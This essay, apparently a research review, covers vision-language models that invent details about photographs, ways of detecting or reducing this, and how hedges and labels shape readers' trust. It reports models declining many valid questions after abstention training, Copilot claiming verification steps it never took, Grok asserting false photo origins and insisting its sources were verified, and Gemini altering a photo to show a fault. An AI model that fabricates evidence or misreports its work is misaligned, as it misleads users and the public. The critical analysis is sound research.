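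A prompt can also reduce mirages, but it leads the model to decline more valid questions. When told to abstain when necessary, the original Qwen model had a mirage rate of 7.0% and declined 38.0% of the valid questions. When it first had to decide whether the image supported the question, its mirage rate was 0.8%, but it declined 71.4% of the valid questions.

### Declining is not labelling

In TIDE, the right response depends on whether the image goes with the question. The bakery print goes with "When was this taken?", so it would count as a valid image, and the first term of the loss would still reward the reference answer. If the training data gave a date for every photograph, TIDE would keep teaching the model to supply one.

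The trained model also accepts or declines a question as a whole. A labelled description has to keep "a dark band", mark "possibly in mourning" as an inference and leave out "fell in France", all in one answer. Training a model to do that would require the right images, paired with answers in which someone had marked what supports each claim.

There is little reason to expect the skill to carry over by itself. In the generic refusal experiment, learning to decline unanswerable questions about the right image didn't help with wrong images, and learning to decline wrong images may not help with unanswerable questions either. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether a model's answers depend on what the image shows, Qwen's accuracy was 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

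Training models to decline might even make them less useful for old photographs. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the valid images, the trained model declined more often, up to 63.0% of the time. Declining is sensible if the blur hides the answer, but someone with a faded print would often prefer a cautious partial answer.

### Asking again without the picture

In the simplest outside check, the user asks the same question in a new conversation without the image and compares the answers. This requires no access to the model's workings.

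Ben-Levi and colleagues used this check to label answers for their study of mirages. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without the image and in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the two texts' word counts. If the model replied that it needed the image, they treated the original answer as relying on the image. If it confidently gave a different answer, they called the case ambiguous, because the model might have used the image for the first answer or made up both.

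The check catches claims that come from the wording of the question. If the owner asks when "this old bakery photograph" was taken and gets 1918 both with and without the image, the picture probably contributed nothing to the date. A repeated answer can still be true. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial and open models, and at least one model answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice and yes/no questions explain much of that, but the figure for the other questions was 17.5%.

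More importantly for old photographs, the check misses inventions prompted by something in the picture. "War widow" depends on the dark band, so it would probably disappear without the print, and the comparison would make it look well supported. Results from Ahmed and colleagues show that an answer can change with the picture without being supported by it. When they swapped the right image for a wrong one of the same kind, the original Qwen model gave a different answer to 86.8% of the questions, yet more than a third of its answers to the wrong images were mirages.

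Software can also compare the picture with the question. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to block questions that didn't fit the image. This lowered Qwen's mirage rate to 6.0% with 25.8% false abstention. That is about as good as TIDE, although the trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%). Such a filter catches a blank or misfiled picture, but it would let through the question about the bakery's date and any year the model invented in reply.

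### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They hope these numbers differ when the answer lacks support, even if the text sounds the same.

Ben-Levi and colleagues got their best results, up to 97% correct, from probes that compared two matched answers, one mirage-like and one not. But a user normally has only one answer. When their simplest probe classified single answers from the matched pairs, it was right 57 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for activity in the model's main path between layers, and probes on its attention heads sometimes did better.

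Ahmed and colleagues adapted the probe's released code to detect blank and wrong images. Under a looser judge that reads only the answer, Qwen's mirage rate was 13.1% with the probe and 6.4% after training on all four image versions. Its accuracy on valid questions was 39.4% with the probe and 50.6% after the training. They had to change what the probe learned to predict, so this is not quite a test of the original method.

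In *HALP*, published in March 2026, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues tried to predict hallucination before a model writes anything. They gave eight open models 10,000 questions about images from six existing tests. A language model judged whether each answer contained a hallucination by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers then trained probes on activations from the vision encoder, the last image token, and the last token of the question, where the model has processed both image and text.

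They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Probes on the last token of the question scored about 0.90 to 0.93 for seven of the models and 0.61 for FastVLM-7B. Probes on vision encoder activations alone scored 0.61 to 0.79.

The higher scores may be partly due to the questions used. Two thirds were yes/no questions, and the training and test questions came from the same six collections, so a probe could have learned which kinds of question each model tends to get wrong. That would help route difficult questions to a person, but it wouldn't show that the probe detects missing evidence in a particular photograph.

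HALP's labels cover invented objects, misread attributes and other conflicts with the reference answer, so its probes may catch several kinds of error. But they give one risk score for the whole answer, before the model writes it. For the bakery print, a high score would mean that the answer may contain an error, but it wouldn't show whether the error will be in the year, the marriage or the number of children. A low score could still precede a long answer with one false detail. Probes also need the model's activations, so users of a commercial chat assistant can't run one unless the developer builds it in.

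### Tying claims to records

None of these checks can establish what happened to the people or places in a photograph, which requires a source outside the image. In *From Scenes to Elements* (May 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues built a system that describes buildings using records about their parts. They tested it on 1,422 photographs of 71 heritage sites in Macau.

The system first runs an object detector that draws boxes around columns, carvings and similar features. A vision-language model compares each box with written descriptions of what the landmark's features look like, and either chooses a match or discards the box. The system then retrieves a record for each matched feature, including its history and symbolism. Finally, a model writes the description from the photograph and these records, with instructions to mention only matched features and base all factual claims on the records.

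On average, a photograph in the collection shows only 34% of its landmark's listed features, so a model that has learned about the building can easily describe a bell tower that is outside the frame.

Three language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for coverage, faithfulness and cohesion. Given the photograph and the whole unfiltered list of candidate features, GPT-4o scored 52.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5. With the system, their scores rose to 75.4 and 80.2. In a separate comparison, a model given only the text for the correct features scored 72.1, and one given the photograph and the features the system had matched scored 74.6, so much of the quality came from having the right records.

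The system is good at preventing historical claims that no record supports, and it makes errors easier to trace. If the description leaves out a visible carving, the detector may have missed it. If a statement contradicts the record, the writing model made the error. But if the system matches a carving to the wrong record, it may cite a genuine source for a false statement. It also inherits any mistakes in the records, and a language model helped write some of those records before people checked them. The rule against unsupported claims is only an instruction in a prompt, so the writing model may break it.

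A labelled description would mark the carving as visible, its identification as inferred, and its history as supplied. The method also depends on knowing the landmark, because that determines which records are available. For the bakery print, somebody would first have to identify the shop. A street directory could then support a claim about its owner, but not about the woman standing outside.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

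Most users will never run a probe or build a record system, so they depend on what the developer trained the model to do. OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the 27 October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gives wrong medication doses and damaging false information about a person as examples of harmful mistakes. Its ways of limiting such harm include having the model try to avoid factual and reasoning errors and express uncertainty.

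That is a looser standard than labelling, because "She was probably a war widow" would meet it. Other instructions may also override the rule. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, the kind of default that context can most easily override, and it ranked below avoiding factual errors.

According to the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI also trained the model on requests with important content removed, such as the image a question refers to, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. To test the result, the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. It classified 9% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

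This looks hard to reconcile with the high mirage rates that Asadi and colleagues found in GPT-5 and other models, but the two tests differ. OpenAI counted answers classified as deceptive, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. Asadi and colleagues counted confident answers of any kind, and probably overcounted them. The answer to a question about a chart is also often a value that nobody could guess from the question's wording, while "What phase is the moon in?" has only a few plausible answers. Asadi and colleagues followed the moon question with "Answer based on the image", which implies that there is one. GPT-5 had also been trained on requests with missing images, so OpenAI's test resembled its training. No experiment has shown which of these differences explain the conflicting results.

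Later results show how much the form of the request can matter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports how often two newer reasoning models tried to answer CharXiv questions without the images.

| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the strict instruction over abstaining. That accounts for only part of the increase, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable, because OpenAI described that measure as the share of deceptive answers rather than attempted answers.

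Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the TIDE-trained version's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. Researchers' test prompts can cause the same problem. The basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a study of how to detect mirages, requires an answer without explanation, and only a letter when there are options, so a model that obeys can't mention that the image is blank.

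The owner of the bakery print would do the same by asking for "the year only". Asking for "the year, or 'unknown' if the picture doesn't show it" also keeps the answer short, and it allows the model to give the right one.

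## Cases in which a model's explanation was taken for evidence

An invented year for the bakery print would mislead one family, but a model's answer about somebody else's photograph can reach thousands of people on a social network, and some of them act on it.

### Gaza photographs placed in Yemen and Iraq

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. The French MP Aymeric Caron posted the picture the next day. Users then asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to verify it. Grok answered that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in 2018. According to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025), Grok also credited it to the photographer Tyler Hicks and *The New York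 Times*.

*Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), an AFP report, says that users shared the answer widely and accused Caron of spreading disinformation. When challenged, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually replied that it had been wrong, but gave the Yemen answer again the next day. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot changes neither its training data nor its later fine-tuning, so the same answer can come back.

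How Grok linked the picture to Yemen isn't public, but it presumably began with a resemblance. Its answer identified the picture as a 2018 photograph from Yemen, which is a much stronger claim than that the two looked alike. Users went further and accused Caron of disinformation. Even if the picture had come from Yemen, he might have made an honest mistake about a photograph that somebody else took.

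A labelled answer might have read as follows (the wording is invented for illustration):

The person who posted this picture says it shows hunger in Gaza. It resembles a 2018 photograph of Amal Hussain in Yemen and may be that photograph, but this is an inference, and the picture could instead show a different child in a different famine. Comparing the two photographs side by side, or finding a news agency's record of this one, would settle which it is. For now, the girl's identity is unknown.

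Someone who had asked in good faith could then have looked for the older photograph before accusing Caron. The label would have helped people less if they read only another user's summary, because "Grok says it's Yemen" leaves it out. It would not have helped readers looking for a reason to attack.

Grok could also have mislabeled the girl's name as "Supplied" and cited *The New York Times*, which most readers would trust. But the claim that Hicks's picture and Caron's were the same was an incorrect inference. A useful answer would have linked to Hicks's photograph so that readers could compare the two.

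AFP also asked Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, where the photograph was taken, and it too answered Yemen. Anyone using the second chatbot to check the first would have taken this as confirmation. But the models may have agreed only because they learned from similar material, in which pictures of starving children often came from Yemen. Le Chat's training included AFP's articles, though this photograph was only days old.

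The week before, Grok had made similar mistakes about two pictures that the Associated Press (AP) published. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared Grok's answers with AP's records. The table also includes the photograph that Caron posted.

| Photograph | Grok's answer | Agency's record |
|---|---|---|
| Girl begging for food | Yazidi girl fleeing on a truck near Sinjar, Iraq, 10 August 2014 | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 |
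| Mother with a malnourished two-year-old | Hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 | Shati refugee camp, Gaza City, 23 July 2025 |
| Girl in her mother's arms | Amal Hussain, Yemen, October 2018 | Mariam Dawwas, Gaza City, 2 August 2025 |

The first answer mentioned a truck, which readers could have looked for in the picture. The second was a reply to a user who had asked only what year the images were from, under a post by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Grok gave a year and a place, then added that the images "do not depict current events in Gaza". That remark made the answer an accusation against Sanders, which users repeated under his post.

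*Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) and *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025), both from the Australian service AAP FactCheck, traced false claims on social media back to these two answers. DW found that many people used the mistaken identification of the girl to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. They were treating Grok's answer as evidence about a famine, though its only support was that Grok had stated it confidently.

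Asking again in another language would not have exposed the error about the mother and child, because Grok repeated it in French and other languages. In other cases the answer does change, which is a good reason for doubt. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) reviewed Grok's replies about footage from the war that began on 28 February 2026 and found that they could change with the wording or language of the question.

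Journalists wrote about these pictures because the answers were wrong and many people had shared them. Nobody collected the questions that Grok answered correctly in the same weeks, so the cases can't show how often it is wrong.

### Searching for a description instead of a picture

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies. They asked the chatbots whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of the picture.

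Only 14 of the 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. If the queries were divided equally among the seven models, it gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers.

These results look much worse than those for street scenes, where the best models name the right country about nine times in ten. One reason is that a model can often infer a country from road signs and buildings, but the Tow Center asked for the photographer's name, which is rarely visible in a news picture, so the model has to find the published record.

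Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of the picture itself, which can lead to any picture that fits the same description. One version of ChatGPT misidentified a kitchen damaged by Morocco's 2023 earthquake as one in wartime Ukraine. The description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" would fit both that kitchen and one in Kharkiv. Grok may have confused the Gaza photographs with older ones in the same way, since "starving child in her mother's arms" fits pictures from many famines.

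A search based on clues can work. Perplexity picked out a Spanish-looking licence plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water in a photograph of flooding in Valencia, and found the right place, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten pictures it got right. Grok picked out many of the same clues, but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy.

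Labels stating the basis for each claim would have helped with the Valencia photograph. A reader who saw "Venice, inferred from the words on a shirt" would probably have dismissed it. Labels would not have helped with the false report Copilot produced on a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake. According to the report, Copilot had read the file's metadata, run the picture through three image search services and consulted US copyright records, and had concluded that John Smith took the picture in Moscow. The uploaded screenshot had no such metadata. If Copilot had been asked for a table of claims and sources, it could have filled the table with similar false details.

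GPT-5 treated a failed search as proof that a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza was AI-generated. It had not found the picture in reputable outlets, where such a striking scene would likely have appeared. Every chatbot tested called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, did so for six. The chatbots often added "likely" or "appears to be" when they correctly called a photograph real, so a hedge was not a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

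The test used only ten photographs, so one unusual picture can shift a model's score considerably. The researchers chose events that often attract misinformation and used only authentic, widely published pictures. The test therefore doesn't measure how the chatbots perform on personal photographs or how often they would accept a fake.

### Fakes and false captions

*When AI Tries To Identify AI* (NDTV, 2025), an AFP report, describes a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People trying to find him asked Google's AI mode whether the picture was real, and the answer was yes. A web developer had made the picture "for fun" with Google's own image generator.

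In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began looking for such errors more systematically. Its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they were checking, and sent it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing the article. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

Some of the errors did not involve pictures. One Gemini model wrongly said that Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Many of the other errors misidentified images or video. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same clip showed a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv and had first been posted by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024. One Gemini model also called it old footage from October 2024. A reader might have found ChatGPT's answer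 the most convincing because it was so specific, but both the country and the date were wrong.

Calculating an error rate from the 39 errors would require the number of answers Full Fact collected. Even that rate would apply only to claims that a fact-checker had already found worth investigating, before its own article was available for a chatbot to find.

OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer channel (an API), which differs from what most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published corrections could have been available. Several models in Full Fact's trial corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles, so Google's result doesn't show how the website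 would have answered earlier.

OpenAI's other objection, which matters more for what a model can see, was that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model couldn't open the link, it never received the picture, and any confident description of it would be invented. This might explain the strangest answers in the trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. Such answers are poor evidence of how well the models read images, but anyone who pastes in a link could be misled in the same way.

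A published correction only sometimes helped. After Full Fact's article on AI-generated pictures of Earth that were supposedly from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model gave the right answer, but two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.

### A fault drawn into the picture

In all these cases, the photograph stayed the same, so anyone could compare it with the model's answer. TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* describes a case in which the model changed the picture. A Reddit user with a broken dryer gave Gemini a photograph of the inside, and Gemini confidently reported a break in the heating element. The user couldn't see one and asked Gemini to mark it with an arrow. Gemini added the arrow but also, in the user's words, "edited the pic to look like a broken coil".

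The user sensibly asked to see the evidence. But image generators often produce a whole new picture from the old one and the request, rather than adding an arrow to the existing photograph, and this request presupposed a break. The coil in the new picture was broken because Gemini had already described it as broken, so the picture added no support to the diagnosis.

The story rests on one user's account, which can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't establish that the real coil was intact, because the dryer was broken and a heating element can fail out of the camera's view.

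A user in the same position would be safer asking for the location in words, such as "the third loop from the left", and looking for it in the original photograph. If the location is marked only in an edited picture, the user can compare it with the original to check whether anything besides the arrow has changed.

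## What labels and hedges do to a reader's belief

Unlike the owner of the broken dryer, who could compare the edited picture with the original, a blind person can't check a description against the picture, so whether they believe the description depends on its wording and on what they already expect.

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first observed six people who were blind or could barely perceive light. The participants used a screen reader to go through 14 Twitter posts, each with a picture and a caption generated by Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong, and four more left out something important. The researchers told participants that a computer had produced the captions and that some would be wrong, and explained hedges such as "I'm not really sure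 but I think".

The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. When a caption didn't fit the post, they made up a connection. Hillary Clinton had posted that the country's best days were not behind it, with a picture of herself walking onto a stage. The caption, which began "I am not really confident", described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the man was elderly, which would explain the remark about best days. *The New York Times* had posted "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?" with a picture of two statues of David, and the caption described a person with a tennis racquet. Another participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

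Like the model in the bakery history, these readers started from a detail that was wrong or unclear and added a story that made it fit.

The participants noticed the hedges. One laughed at them, and another called the confidence levels the least useful information he had been given. But the hedges seem to have prepared them only for small mistakes. One man said he would understand if the tennis racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball.

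People's accounts of their own caution were also unreliable. One woman said she trusted the captions only about half the time and asked her daughter to check pictures before sharing them. But she admitted she would probably have shared the Clinton post, thinking it showed a skateboarder.

### Wording that stresses error

MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of the hedges online with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Everyone read the same ten posts and captions, but each person got one of four kinds of hedge. These were the four versions for a caption about a cat on a counter:

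| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In words | "I'm really confident" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" |
| In numbers | "There's an 80% chance" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |

Wording that stressed error made people more sceptical of the four captions that didn't fit their posts. Average trust in them was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the other wording. People also rated these captions less helpful for understanding the picture, at 3.4 out of 5 instead of 3.8. Hedging in words rather than numbers made no significant difference.

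The effect on trust is small, and part of it may come from a difference in meaning rather than wording. For the least certain captions, the two verbal versions were "I'm only sort of confident" and "I have absolutely no idea, but my best guess is". The second expresses much more doubt. Three of the four ill-fitting captions used this pair.

A caption can also fit its post and still be wrong. "A bear is swimming in the water" suited a post about wildlife photographs, but the picture showed two otters. People who got the wording that stressed error rated captions that fitted their posts as slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). The wording therefore made people rely more on their own sense of plausibility, which doesn't help them spot a plausible invention like the war widow.

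Stated confidence hardly affected trust, which averaged 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones. It was sometimes right to ignore the stated confidence, because the software gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse.

### Several descriptions side by side

Newer models write much longer descriptions, which may contain one wrong number or colour among correct details. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether blind readers can find such errors by learning where several descriptions disagree.

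Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe nine difficult images three times. The images included a map, a graph and blurry photographs taken by blind people. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then had up to four minutes per image to name any claim that seemed false, impossible to verify from the image, or a matter of opinion.

Each participant got a single description for three of the images and a list of all nine descriptions for another three. For the rest, they got a text in which another model had merged the nine descriptions ("a marble or glass or wood top") and summarised where the descriptions agreed and disagreed. The table adds up all the claims that participants named.

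| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims named as unreliable | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Correctly named as false | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Correctly named as unverifiable | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Wrongly named as either | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants called nearly five times as many claims false or unverifiable with the combined version as with a single description. That ratio overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors. But these judgments were also more often correct, at 88% with the combined version and 78% with a single description. The study doesn't report how many errors participants missed.

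With several descriptions, participants relied almost entirely on disagreement, which accounted for 112 of the 118 claims they named in the combined version. With a single description, they mostly objected to missing details, and hedged language accounted for only 5 of the 24 claims they named.

Disagreement between models can reveal an error only if at least one model avoids it. One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything on which all the models agreed. But models can make the same mistake. Grok and Le Chat both placed a photograph from Gaza in Yemen. If all nine descriptions of the bakery print mentioned a war widow, she would appear under "Agreements". Disagreement can also make readers doubt something true. One participant distrusted a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

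The combined version was much better than the list for finding false claims, but barely better for finding unverifiable ones (28 against 27), which are the claims a labelled description is supposed to mark. When the researchers tried the system on pictures of people, the models refused to describe the people's appearance or stayed vague, so the study provides little evidence of how readers would judge a claim about a marriage or a family.

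Participants disagreed about how to show the level of support for a claim. Five preferred to see which models had made the claim, four preferred a percentage, and four wanted no indicator because the text was easier to follow without one. Only two chose phrases such as "moderately supported", which several others found ambiguous. An "inferred" label could also be ambiguous if nobody explains how strong the inference is.

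### Hedges on answers without pictures

A larger experiment on hedges used medical questions, so its results carry over to photographs only by analogy. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes/no questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. Everyone could look things up elsewhere.

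One group saw these answers without hedges. A second group saw a first-person hedge on half of them ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and a third saw an impersonal hedge on half ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. The figures are percentages estimated by a statistical model.

| | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
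|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| No AI answers | 58.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges significantly increased overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, so this doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better. The groups did differ in their willingness to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. The label "inferred" is impersonal, so the result for impersonal hedges is probably the better guide to its effect.

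Even when the AI's wrong answers included hedges, people got most of those questions wrong. People who saw no AI answers got about 65% of the same questions right.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. Hedges still helped because the AI was wrong so often. With a more accurate system, random hedges could do harm. Suppose the system is right on a share $p$ of questions. If a hedge raises people's accuracy by $g$ when the system is wrong and lowers it by $l$ when the system is right, the overall change is

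$$\Delta = (1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

Impersonal hedges raised accuracy on the AI's wrong answers from 32.8% to 48.0%, so $g = 15.2$ points, and lowered accuracy on its right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%, so $l = 11.7$ points. Random hedges therefore help only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 9 points. These estimates are too rough to give an exact threshold, but they show why a model shouldn't hedge everything. Hedges are much more useful when they appear mainly on claims that are likely to be wrong.

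Hedges also prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Searching helps with a medical question, which has an answer online, but someone who reads that a stranger in an old photograph was "possibly a widow" may have nothing to look up.

### Reasons and sources

A labelled description also gives a reason for each inference, and reasons can be persuasive even when they are bad. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

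This experiment, too, tested text answers, but the same risk could arise with photographs. "She may be in mourning, because she has a dark band on her sleeve" may convince more people than "She may be in mourning", even though the band could equally be a sleeve garter. Mentioning the garter puts an objection beside the reason, and might work as a visible inconsistency does. But an alternative explanation isn't quite an inconsistency, so its effect would need a separate test.

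The finding on sources supports naming the source of every supplied statement. Naming a source helps only if it exists and the reader can open it, unlike the records Copilot claimed to have consulted about the Myanmar photograph.

### Statements without a label

If a description marks only its doubtful statements, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that warnings on some false news headlines made people slightly less likely to believe those headlines, but also made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. This response is reasonable if readers assume that a fact-checker has looked at every headline.

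Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether hedging some answers also makes the others seem more reliable. If so, people should be worse at rejecting wrong answers that have no hedge. They got 43.6% of those questions right when other answers had first-person hedges, 32.8% when the hedges were impersonal, and 33.0% when no answers had hedges. These figures show no clear sign of the effect, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this comparison, and all their estimates have wide margins of error.

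A participant in the study by Chen and colleagues made a similar mistake when she treated the lack of a hedge as evidence of reliability. She judged a single description of a graph to be very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps" and "sounded more factual". According to the researchers, that image was among those with the most factual errors. This isn't the implied truth effect, because she had no marked statements to compare the description with.

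In a second experiment, about which headlines people would share, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified. The implied truth effect then disappeared, presumably because a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. This is a reason to label every statement in a description, including those about what is visible. But readers may then take the label "visible" to mean that a statement has been checked, and models sometimes describe a part as visible when someone has erased it from the photograph.

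### A picture that adds belief but no evidence

Sighted readers have a different problem, because a picture beside a claim can make the claim seem truer without supporting it. Newman, Garry and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012). Some people saw celebrities' names and quickly judged the claim that each one was alive, while others judged the claim that each one was dead. Some names came with a photograph of the person at work, which didn't indicate whether they were alive.

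When the name was unfamiliar, the photograph made people more likely to accept either claim, though it couldn't have been evidence for both. One explanation is that a photograph makes a claim easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

The experiment used short claims that no model had written, but the bakery history resembles them. The print shows a woman, a shop and two children, so a reader can easily imagine her running the business alone, but could just as easily imagine that she was a customer.

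Newman and colleagues also found that a few words of description could raise belief much as photographs did. Accurate visible details, even irrelevant ones, might therefore make a weak inference more convincing. For example, the long coats and the lettering on the sign don't support the claim that the woman was a widow, but a reader who has just checked both may be more inclined to believe it. A column that names the detail behind each inference at least lets the reader notice that the coats aren't among the reasons.

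### Labels that get lost

People can also drop a label when they repeat a statement. The woman who would have shared the Clinton post called it "a photo of a skateboarder", although the caption had begun with a warning that it might be wrong. The participant who read about the tennis racquet said, "Okay, so it's a tennis player." Both left out the hedge within moments of hearing it. These are only two remarks, but both are about machine-written captions.

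Careful writers also drop hedges when they repeat a claim. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim about a muscle disease through a network of scientific papers. He found hypotheses that came to be treated as fact only because later papers cited them as fact.

Archives could face the same problem with descriptions written by models. *ArchiveGPT* (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a vision-language model's catalogue descriptions of photographs can approach the quality of human-written ones, and how such a model might fit into cataloguing. Even if the descriptions were good overall, labels marking what the model inferred could still be lost. If a cataloguer pasted "a widow outside her bakery" into a record without noting that a model had inferred it, later readers would reasonably take it as the archive's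 own statement.

The position of the label also matters. In the labelled description of the bakery print, "The woman may be in mourning" keeps its hedge if someone copies only that line. If the line were "The woman is in mourning" under the heading "Inferred", copying only that line would omit the heading that marks it as an inference.

Memory can fail in a similar way. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, they were asked about a security camera at the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", when the robbers had arrived on foot.

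One of these groups answered a written survey, and another answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers, and the researchers had told it to agree with people and reinforce what they said. The table shows how many of the five planted details people remembered on average.

| | Straight afterwards | One week later |
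|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that reinforced answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The reinforcing chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the other conditions on the first test, and they were still there a week later. People who talked to it were also more confident in their false memories than people who saw no misleading questions. The difference in false memories between these two groups narrowed from 1.28 details to 0.82, because the group without misleading questions made more mistakes after a week. Some of the false details may have come from the memory tests themselves.

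The chatbot's example reply hedges in the wrong place. After someone had accepted the false detail, the chatbot confirmed that there was a camera and added that "This camera likely captured crucial footage of the robbers' vehicle". "Likely" applies to what the camera recorded, while the reply presents the vehicle as fact. Similarly, "Her husband probably fell in France that spring" expresses doubt about how he died but not about whether she had a husband.

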